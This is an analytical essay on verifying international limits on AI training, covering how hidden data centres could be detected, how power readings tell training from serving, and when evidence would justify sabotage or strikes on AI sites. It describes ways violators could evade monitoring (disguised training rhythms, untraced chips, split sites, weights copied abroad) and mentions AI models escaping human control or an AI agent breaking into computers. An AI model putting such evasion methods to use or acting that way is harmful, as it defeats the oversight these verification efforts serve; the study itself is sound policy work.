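Outside observers can often establish that a large site exists and estimate its electricity use, which shows roughly how many chips it could hold. It is harder to establish what the computers do and who uses them. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state acting alone can learn the broad shape of a rival's investment in computing and power, but has no reliable access to the details of what the computers do. The buildings reveal little about this, because the same site may experiment on, train and run AI models, as explained in *Data Centers* by Epoch AI, a research group that maps large data centres from public sources. Epoch AI also warns, as quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that AI companies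 rent computing power under arrangements that are sometimes secret, so even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who uses it.

Suppose satellite images make analysts 95 per cent sure that a site is a data centre and, if it is, 90 per cent sure that it holds AI chips. If they can be only 50 per cent sure that the chips are being used for training and, if so, 50 per cent sure that the training exceeds the limit, the chance that all four claims are true is about 21 per cent. Sharper images that removed all doubt about the first two claims would raise it only to 25 per cent.

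### How large the site would be

The largest AI data centres are very hard to hide. Meta's Prometheus in New Albany, Ohio, draws about 691 megawatts (MW) and has cost $18 billion to build so far, according to Epoch AI estimates reported by TechSpot. But a violator would build only as much as the forbidden training required, which would depend on where the agreement set the limit.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for controlling AI. Four of them would ban training runs above a fixed number of arithmetic operations, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of the theoretical maximum for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip performs:

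4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹ operations

A run of 10²⁷ operations would need about 290,000 such chips and 290 MW, at roughly a kilowatt per chip. A run of 10²⁴ would need only 290 chips and 0.29 MW, which is unremarkable for a commercial building. The cooling equipment that gives a data centre away shrinks too:

| H100-equivalent chips | Power | Operations in 100 days | Typical cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
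| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 3.5 × 10²³ | small units on a 12-metre container |

Better training methods also let developers reach the same ability with less computing each year. If the computing required fell by two-thirds annually, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. An agreement could lower its computing limit to keep up, but monitors would then have to find much smaller buildings.

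A cheater might also split the training across several sites. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume the worst case, in which distant data centres will be able to train one model together with little loss of efficiency. Under that assumption, ten 10 MW sites could replace one 100 MW site.

### Satellite images and electricity

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations as features that distinguish AI data centres in satellite images. Analysts can also track land clearing and roof construction. Large sites open in stages over months or years, so analysts may have plenty of time to notice one before it is finished.

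Koopmanschap and Barten take their detection rate from a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to identify data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. With only four such sites in the sample, the true detection rate for small sites could still be as high as about half. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW boundary depends on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. The boundary also assumes that owners are not trying to hide their sites. If they are, Koopmanschap and Barten think monitors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

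A cooling tower on a small building is a useful signature because only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have one. But it indicates heavy cooling, which a building can need without running AI. The Pulitzer Center reports that a telecommunications company's data centre in Pando, Uruguay, creates a heat island visible from space, though it handles the usual traffic of phone backups and e-mail.

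Electricity records are also ambiguous. An AI data centre draws a large, steady load day and night, unlike an office or a shop, but so do smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. The American government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with an average capacity of 75 MW. Investigators also need the electricity company's cooperation to see the records, and a government hiding a site would presumably forbid it.

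### Chips, staff, network traffic and insiders

Chip purchases are perhaps the best evidence of how much hidden computing is possible. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced processors, and three firms make the special memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, report that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world and that researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the remainder could also be traced, leaving around a million untraced. That is a rough and high ceiling on the size of the largest hidden cluster. If all million chips were as good as an H100, they could complete three training runs of 10²⁷ operations at once.

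An untraced chip may belong to a small cloud company or be sitting in a reseller's warehouse. Even evidence that a chip was smuggled proves little about whether it is used for training. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to more than a dozen countries, so smuggling shows that a buyer wanted to evade American rules, and an ordinary company in one of those countries has as much reason to do so as a secret military project. Sales records may also identify the owner of the chips without showing where they are.

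A covert project's staff are harder to hide than their numbers suggest, because specialists know one another. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, counted the people credited in the papers on OpenAI's GPT-4 (287), Meta's Llama 3 (529) and Google's Gemini (1,254). If dozens of leading researchers stop publishing and move to the same remote town, they may have joined a covert project, or a company that guards its trade secrets. As AI systems take over more of the research, a covert project will need fewer people.

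Network traffic is weaker evidence. A data centre that serves the public exchanges data with its users all day, whereas a training run at a single site needs little outside traffic. But a bank's backup centre or a scientific supercomputer can have just as little. Heavy traffic between several sites might come from training one model across them, or from a company copying its files.

Only an insider could say outright what the chips are doing and who ordered it. Intelligence agencies have often told the IAEA about nuclear violations that its own inspectors had missed, and they might do the same for AI violations. But an insider may lie, as the defector known as Curveball did about mobile laboratories in Iraq, so investigators would want details they could check, such as delivery dates or the layout of a room. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national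 intelligence are the methods closest to being ready for use. They say it is unclear how well any of them would work, because a violator could confine the secret to a few loyal people and watch them closely.

### Telling training from serving

A power meter can provide evidence of training without relying on the owner's word. In most large training runs, the chips calculate together, pause to exchange results and start again about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Serving a model to users doesn't produce this rhythm because power use then depends on when requests arrive.

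*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that follows this rhythm even as its pace drifts. In simulations, it recognised at least 96 per cent of undisguised training from five minutes of readings, and wrongly flagged serving as training 1 per cent of the time. There are 288 five-minute periods in a day, so acting on each alarm would mean about three false accusations a day against a site that only did serving. With a full day of readings, the false-alarm rate was 0.1 per cent, and the method still caught at least 87 per cent of runs that used the most effective of eight disguises. In small-scale tests, training an equally good model with that disguise took roughly two to four times as much computing.

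The power readings behind these impressive figures came from a mathematical model, not a working data centre. Kimpson and colleagues also warn that other work with a similar rhythm sets off the alarm, so the low false-alarm rates apply only to sites that are serving users as declared. Developers now do much of their training by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from the better ones. While the model produces answers, the chips do much the same work as when they serve users, which may make the rhythm harder to detect.

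Somebody also has to attach the meter to the right cable, so monitors can use it to check a known site if the owner lets them in, but not to find a hidden one.

### A base-rate example

A 2023 estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite put the number of data centres above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, probably an undercount. Suppose there are 1,000, and five are training above an agreed limit. Analysts look for a signature, such as a large new cooling plant with no known customers, that appears at 80 per cent of violators and 5 per cent of lawful sites. It marks four violators and about 50 lawful sites, so the chance that a marked site is a violator is:

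4 ÷ (4 + 50) = 0.07

Suppose monitors could meter all 54 marked sites for a day. If the simulated rates held, the monitors would catch three or four violators and flag almost none of the sites that only serve users. But if ten of the lawful sites were training smaller models, the meter would flag those too, because it detects training but doesn't measure the size of the run. About one in four flagged sites would then be breaking the agreement. To tell which ones, monitors would need to know how many chips each site had and how long they had been running.

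With a lower power limit, a much smaller share of the sites showing the signature would be violators. The same 2023 estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW. If there are 20,000, again with five violators, and the fainter signature of a small site appears at 30 per cent of violators and 5 per cent of lawful sites, about 1,000 lawful sites would show it. Only about one in 670 of the sites showing it would be a violator.

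### Proposed systems of verification

Monitors with access could do far better. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) separates methods that need little or no access from those that need the suspected state's permission or special rules for its hardware. Most of the ambitious proposals are in the second group.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, two use devices attached to them (network taps and sensors such as power meters), and three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Once fully developed, each layer could check compliance by itself. The layers are also largely independent, so a trick that defeats one should not defeat the rest. The scheme uses satellite images and public records only as supplements, because a determined owner can get round them. The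 main difficulty is that engineers have yet to build or properly test much of the technology.

Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules about computing in data centres, but probably could after a few years of serious effort. In their design, equipment in the data centre produces *cryptographic commitments*, short codes that tie the owner to particular data without revealing it. The owner later supplies the data to a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected. A program there confirms that the data matches the codes and tests whether the work obeyed the rules, without showing either side the other's secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a related system that would monitor the cables connecting a group of chips to the outside, so that nobody could secretly send out the results of undeclared work, and estimates that a small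 team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. These timetables come from people who favour the technology, and they don't include the time governments would take to agree on it.

Such equipment would also address part of Iran's complaint that inspections give its enemies targeting information, because a program can report whether a rule was broken without disclosing anything else. But the data centre's location would no longer be secret.

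These methods work best on sites that states have declared. Koopmanschap and Barten found that existing proposals focus more on checking that monitored sites comply than on finding hidden ones, although efforts to find hidden sites fail first as limits are lowered. They are more confident in tracking every new chip from the factory to a monitored building. That would stop the hidden stock of chips from growing, but monitors would still have to look for the chips already sold.

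### How AI evidence differs from nuclear evidence

Inspectors found particles of processed uranium at al-Kibar even though Israel had bombed the reactor and Syria had then demolished and buried the remains. Training an AI model leaves no isotopic or chemical trace. It produces a file that the owner can copy to another country and then delete from the site, and the chips look the same afterwards. Unless records survive, inspectors who arrived a year later might learn only that the building could have trained a model.

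Photographs from inside a suspected AI training site would also be less informative than those from inside al-Kibar, which showed a reactor vessel, an object with few possible uses. A picture of 10,000 AI chips would settle the second of the five claims but not the third, because the same chips could be training a model, answering customers' questions or doing scientific calculations.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares the nuclear agency's methods with possible AI equivalents one by one. Some carry over fairly well. Nuclear inspectors check a plant's design during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same in data centres. Inspectors also account for nuclear material, and AI monitors could compare the work a site's chips could have done with the work its owner declared.

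The International Atomic Energy Agency has a legal right to inspect nuclear sites in most countries, although Iran now obstructs it. No inspectorate has a right to enter a data centre, and nearly every company would turn away foreign officials who asked to examine its computers. A refusal is therefore about as likely from an innocent company as from one hiding a training site (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

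AI is easier to monitor than uranium enrichment in one respect. For now, hardly anyone can make advanced AI chips without the few companies that dominate their production, whereas a state may be able to mine its own uranium and build its own centrifuges.

### Laboratories that use AI to design weapons

A government might instead suspect that a laboratory is using AI to design a weapon, such as a new nerve agent. The model would be poor evidence of this. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and the scientists might rent them in another country, so the laboratory would need no cooling towers or special power line. Drug companies also use similar models to look for medicines. If 60 per cent of weapons laboratories and 50 per cent of ordinary laboratories used such a model, finding one would raise the probability that a laboratory was designing weapons from 10 per cent to only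 12 per cent.

To make the substance, the scientists would still need ingredients, suitable equipment, protective ventilation and somewhere to test the result. If 40 per cent of weapons laboratories and 1 per cent of ordinary laboratories buy a certain nerve-agent ingredient, evidence of that purchase would raise the same suspicion from 10 per cent to 82 per cent. Investigators would therefore look for much the same things as at al-Shifa and Barzah, and would face the same problems of contamination, dual use and chain of custody.

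Nuclear weapons laboratories are a partial exception, because a large computer there is itself a sign of serious work. But these laboratories have used supercomputers to simulate explosions for decades, and a new supercomputer could look just like an AI data centre from above.

Verification research offers little help here. Harack and colleagues consider rules for weapons that contain AI, which is a different problem from laboratories that use it. They expect only limited verification of such rules even after five years of serious effort, partly because armed forces would not want to reveal how their weapons work.

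AI may matter more to how soon a site becomes dangerous. A good model could spare scientists many failed experiments, so analysts who base their estimates on older programmes may expect the weapon too late. They would need evidence that the model had helped, such as a shorter series of tests or earlier orders for production equipment, before moving the date earlier.

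## When the evidence would justify acting against an AI site

Some AI researchers think governments should be ready to sabotage or bomb a site where somebody is training a dangerous model, and others expect governments to do so whether or not they should. They fear that a capable enough model could kill everyone or give one country power over all others. They have written much more about that danger than about how sure a government would have to be that a particular site posed it.

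### Proposals for sabotage and force

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It is meant to deter states from building superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that built it first might dominate the others, or lose control of it and endanger them all. Its rivals therefore have a motive to disable the project early, and a state that expects this has less reason to begin.

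"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a ladder of escalation that starts with espionage. Next comes covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data, then open cyberattacks on cooling or power systems, and then physical attacks on data centres, which the paper considers probably unnecessary. Finally, a state threatens things unrelated to AI. The paper denies advocating attacks and presents mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) as a description of where the major powers already stand.

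On the evidence needed to act, *Superintelligence Strategy* says only that a state can expect to lose its project "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". This is a prediction, and the chapter on deterrence sets no standard for how much evidence the rival should have before acting. Its escalation ladder ranks actions by severity, without specifying the evidence each one requires. If one rival's belief is enough, the most suspicious rival decides whether a project is attacked. With five rivals, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly condemning a harmless project, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one will.

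Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), went further in Time magazine in 2023, calling for an international agreement to shut down all large training runs. In a passage quoted by Data Center Dynamics, he wrote that if "intelligence says that a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster" (a group of the chips used to train most AI models), governments should fear a war less than a breach of the ban and "be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike". He did not specify there how confident the intelligence agencies should be. In 2002, American intelligence agencies wrongly judged with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

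A more detailed draft treaty by MIRI researchers, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Its overview of enforcement lists export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and then "Disrupt ASI development if needed" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). The phrase doesn't specify what would count as need. Scher and colleagues also write that governments must be able to verify compliance "to their satisfaction", which would let each government choose its own standard of proof.

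The treaty would make one kind of violation much easier to prove, because it would ban anyone from gathering more computing power outside monitored buildings than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide (about $500,000 worth in 2025). Inspectors who found 17 such chips in an undeclared basement would not have to show what the chips were doing. But at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, those chips would need more than four and a half years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Proof of a violation is therefore a good reason to seize the chips or impose sanctions, but it may be almost no evidence of danger.

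### Objections to deterrence by sabotage

A threat deters best when everyone knows what would trigger it. MAIM targets "destabilizing" projects, but Hendrycks and colleagues write that large companies are already funding projects meant to produce superintelligence. A rival that judged projects by their declared aims would already have grounds to attack. They concede that defining thresholds and monitoring rival projects are "wicked" problems with no final technical solution. They propose that states agree on an escalation ladder in advance and distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary consumer services. This would make it clearer how a state might respond, but it would not settle how capable a model has to be before anyone responds.

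*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that mutual sabotage would be stable only if each side had enough visibility into the other's work, as well as the means to disrupt it. Hendrycks and colleagues think this visibility is easy to get. They write that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres, and that one undisclosed flaw in an iPhone or Slack is enough to spy on most AI companies. The satellite claim holds for the very largest sites, but the classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten relied on missed every data centre below 10 MW in its small sample. The spying claim may be true of companies, but a covert state project could ban its staff from using iPhones or Slack.

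*Against racing to AGI* (2025) grants that mutual deterrence could slow both sides down, and that physical attacks are a last resort under MAIM. Its main concern is that the milder options may stop working. A project could use better AI surveillance to catch infiltrators and better security to keep hackers out. Deterrence would then depend entirely on the threat of missiles, which the paper calls dangerously unstable.

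Hendrycks and colleagues suggest developing more kinds of cyberattack, so that states need not resort to missiles, and building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would endanger fewer people. Because both measures would make attacks less harmful, they would also lower the action threshold. A government could reasonably attack on weaker evidence, and governments might therefore attack innocent sites more often, though with less harm each time.

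Secret sabotage also puts innocent rivals at risk of retaliation. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as useful cover for an attacker. But a government may also mistake a software fault for sabotage. Suppose rivals sabotage one run in 50, sabotage always works, and one in ten of the other runs fails by itself. Only about one failure in six is then due to sabotage, so a government that retaliated after every failure would be wrong about five times out of six.

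### How much danger a strike would remove

The most serious practical objection is that destroying a data centre may not destroy the model. In the formula for the action threshold, this lowers *e*, the share of the danger that a strike removes. In invented units, let *L* (the harm from a real site left alone) be 100, *C* (the cost of any strike) 10, and *W* (the added harm of hitting a harmless site) 20. The threshold is:

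(10 + 20) / (100e + 20)

The government needs to be 43 per cent sure if a strike removes half of the danger, 75 per cent sure if it removes a fifth, and 100 per cent sure if it removes a tenth.

An AI project can lower *e* more easily than a nuclear one can. Its engineers regularly save copies of the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, in case a machine fails, and they can keep a copy in another country. They can also divide the work among several sites, so that a strike on one destroys only a fraction of their chips.

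Even if the project ends, someone else may soon build an equally capable model. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by about four months. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not make others stop, the next developer would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up.

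Suppose a government is planning for the next 24 months. A raid sets a covert project back by a year, but an equally dangerous model appears elsewhere after four months. The raid has then delayed the danger by four months out of 24, so *e* is about 0.17 and the threshold is 82 per cent. If there is also an even chance that the project has a spare copy and can resume at once, *e* falls to 0.08, and even certainty about the site would not justify the raid.

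The four-month figure may be too pessimistic for a secret site, because it describes released models. Developers of open models can learn from the published answers of closed ones, but not from a model that nobody outside the site has used. A working treaty would raise *e* much further, because monitors would also hold back other developers. The case for force is therefore stronger under a treaty that nearly everybody obeys than in the present race, where Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threats to arise.

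Fast followers also affect *L*, but the effect depends on what the government fears. If it fears that a rival will gain a monopoly on power, a competitor four months behind makes that less likely and so reduces the reason to strike. If it fears that any such model might escape human control, every follower is another source of the same danger, so destroying the first project achieves little.

A raid early in a training run destroys most of what the project has, but the evidence is weakest then, as it is with a reactor. A raid after the run may miss a finished model that somebody has already sent abroad.

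### When the feared harm is extinction

People who support force can reply that these terms matter little if AI could kill everyone. Scher and colleagues cite surveys in which many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 per cent. They consider even that risk unacceptable, and note that nuclear regulators impose strict rules to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. If *L* is large enough, a government could act on a faint suspicion even if a strike would probably fail.

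The argument is valid, but the 10 per cent figure covers AI development as a whole, and the formula requires the expected harm from one site. The table gives the threshold for sites that add different amounts to the chance of extinction, assuming that extinction counts as 1,000,000 units and that a strike would remove a fifth of the danger. In the last column, the strike also has a 1 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war a tenth as bad as extinction, which adds 1,000 to *C*.

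| Chance of extinction the site adds | L | Threshold | Threshold with risk of nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1.5% | 51% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 14% | never |
| 0.01% | 100 | 75% | never |

A government that uses the first row for every illegal data centre is making a very strong claim about each of them. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two models that anyone can download, took four to five times as much computing as their draft treaty would allow. With the same methods, a secret training run slightly above the limit would produce a weaker model than those already on people's own computers. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit low because nobody knows what scale is dangerous and because better methods get more ability from the same computing. These reasons support a strict rule, but they don't justify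 assuming that whoever breaks it is about to end the world.

The last column is the harder problem for advocates of force, because several of the states best able to build a dangerous model in secret have nuclear weapons. As with the one percent doctrine, the small chance that the strike itself causes a disaster has to count too. In the second row, including that chance raises the threshold from a mere suspicion to a probability of more than 50 percent.

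The argument also needs *e* to be above zero. If the survivors of a raid would start again underground, faster and with fewer safety tests, the raid would increase the danger, and a larger *L* would only make it worse. Saddam Hussein's response to the bombing of Osirak illustrates this risk. An extreme *L* can therefore justify acting on incomplete evidence only against a site that may be running something far beyond existing models and whose owner cannot easily retaliate or start again.

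### Data centres attacked in the 2026 Iran war

Iran has already attacked commercial data centres, for reasons unrelated to stopping AI training. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones hit sites run by Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon said that drones "directly struck" two data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a drone landing near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Kahn (2026) reports that banking and payments were among the services that failed.

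Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed that the data centres supported its enemies' military operations. Researchers at Just Security, quoted by NDTV, replied that the United States requires cloud companies to keep military data on American soil or on military bases. They said that storing it in Amazon's Gulf data centres would have needed special authorisation, and that they did not know whether anyone had given it. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* adds that the American military runs the unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's cloud, but that the military has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its work.

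The fact that Amazon has military customers is weak evidence about any one of its buildings, since it would be true whether or not these three held military data. The rule about where to store such data is better evidence, and it suggests that they held none, though a secret exception is possible. The public evidence falls far short of establishing military use.

IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* recounts that the Guard then threatened 18 American technology companies at the end of March, accusing them of supplying targeting data for assassinations. It soon claimed to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai and to have "destroyed" Amazon's in Bahrain, but nobody could verify this. Later it claimed to have destroyed the Bahrain site's central infrastructure, this time in retaliation for an American strike on an unfinished nuclear power station. The later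 claim casts doubt on the earlier one, since the site had supposedly been destroyed already. W.Media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* found no confirmation from Amazon.

These attacks show why shared data centres make poor targets even when the suspicion is correct. If a building serves both an army and a bank, a strike cuts off the bank's customers whether or not the suspicion is correct, so that harm belongs in *C*, which is certain, and not in *W*. Moving 15 units from *W* to *C* (a *C* of 25 and a *W* of 5) raises the threshold from 43 to 55 per cent when a strike removes half of the danger. When a strike removes only a fifth, the threshold was 75 per cent before the move, and after it no level of confidence would justify a strike. The harm can also last. At the end of April, Amazon said its UAE region still could not reliably support its customers.

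### Matching the response to the evidence

Bombing is the response that demands the most proof, and governments have several milder ones. The same formula can rank them if each has its own costs. These figures are again invented, with *L* at 100:

| Response | C | W | e | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private inquiry | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 4% |
| Demand for access | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 14% |
| Export limits | 3 | 5 | 0.2 | 32% |
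| Covert disruption | 5 | 10 | 0.2 | 50% |
| Attack | 10 | 20 | 0.2 | 75% |

A large new cooling plant with no known customers, which in the earlier example meant a 7 per cent chance of a violation, would justify only asking the host government about it. If the answer did not fit the visible facts, or a power meter recorded training at a site declared to be serving users, the suspecting government could reasonably demand to send inspectors. Nearly every innocent company would refuse if the demand came without safeguards, so the government should offer to protect trade secrets. It should not threaten to bomb the site whether or not inspectors are admitted. That kind of threat has left Iran with little to gain from opening Pickaxe Mountain.

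Limiting exports to a particular buyer requires evidence of where its chips went and who controls them. Governments also limit exports to whole countries, without proving anything about any one site. In November 2026 the United States restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in other countries' data centres. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* explains that Chinese organisations had been renting computing power that they could not buy. A government can impose a general rule without accusing anyone, and can repeal it if it proves mistaken. But such a rule also burdens customers who have done nothing suspicious. Analysts expect the new curbs to test the two countries' fragile détente, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

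A government should have good evidence for all five claims in an accusation of covert training, including who is responsible, before it covertly disrupts a site. No outsider will check the evidence for a secret operation, and malicious software can spread from the suspected site to other computers, such as servers a hospital rents nearby. Officials may be tempted to accept weaker evidence because a cyberattack kills nobody directly and may never become public.

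An attack should meet the highest standard. Five claims that are each 95 per cent likely, given the ones before, have a joint probability of 77 per cent, barely above the threshold in the table. The government would also need to know that the weights were not somewhere else, because otherwise *e* would be too low. Probably only an insider could tell it that. It would still face the legal objection that training a model is not an armed attack.

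The thresholds in the table compare each response with doing nothing, which makes the severe ones look better than they are. Suppose bombing would remove 30 per cent of the danger and sabotage 20 per cent. Bombing is then better than doing nothing if the government is more than 60 per cent sure, but it is better than sabotage only above 75 per cent. If the government is 65 per cent sure, an adviser who compares bombing only with doing nothing will lead it to bomb when sabotage would be better.

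### Who could judge the evidence

Under MAIM, each state judges its rivals for itself. The MIRI treaty would create an Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, and a technical body to coordinate verification. If these two rivals agreed about a third country, their judgment would be fairly convincing, since neither has much reason to do the other a favour. But if one suspected the other, a council with only these two members would have no neutral member to judge the evidence.

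Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system might eventually do some of the judging, though they call the idea speculative. It would examine a site's code and commands on the spot and report only whether the site was building a forbidden model. This would protect trade secrets better than a human inspector could, but the system would first have to be built, and both sides would have to trust it.

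The only official arrangement between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, is much more modest. They held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's state news agency confirmed the dialogue and added that the countries would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026).

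Progress since then has been slow. On 10 November Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that each side would alert the other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, said the next round was due on 27 November, but it is unclear whether it took place.

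Trump and Xi did meet in Shenzhen that month. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor one.

The incident channel is meant for governments to report trouble with their own models, not to accuse each other of hiding data centres. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be to count. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the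 most that relations between the two countries allow.

Still, the two governments could agree to use a channel with technical staff at both ends for a private inquiry, the mildest response in the table. Any government would deny the charge, so the one inquiring should ask for information it can check, such as the site's customers, its chip deliveries or a day of power readings.
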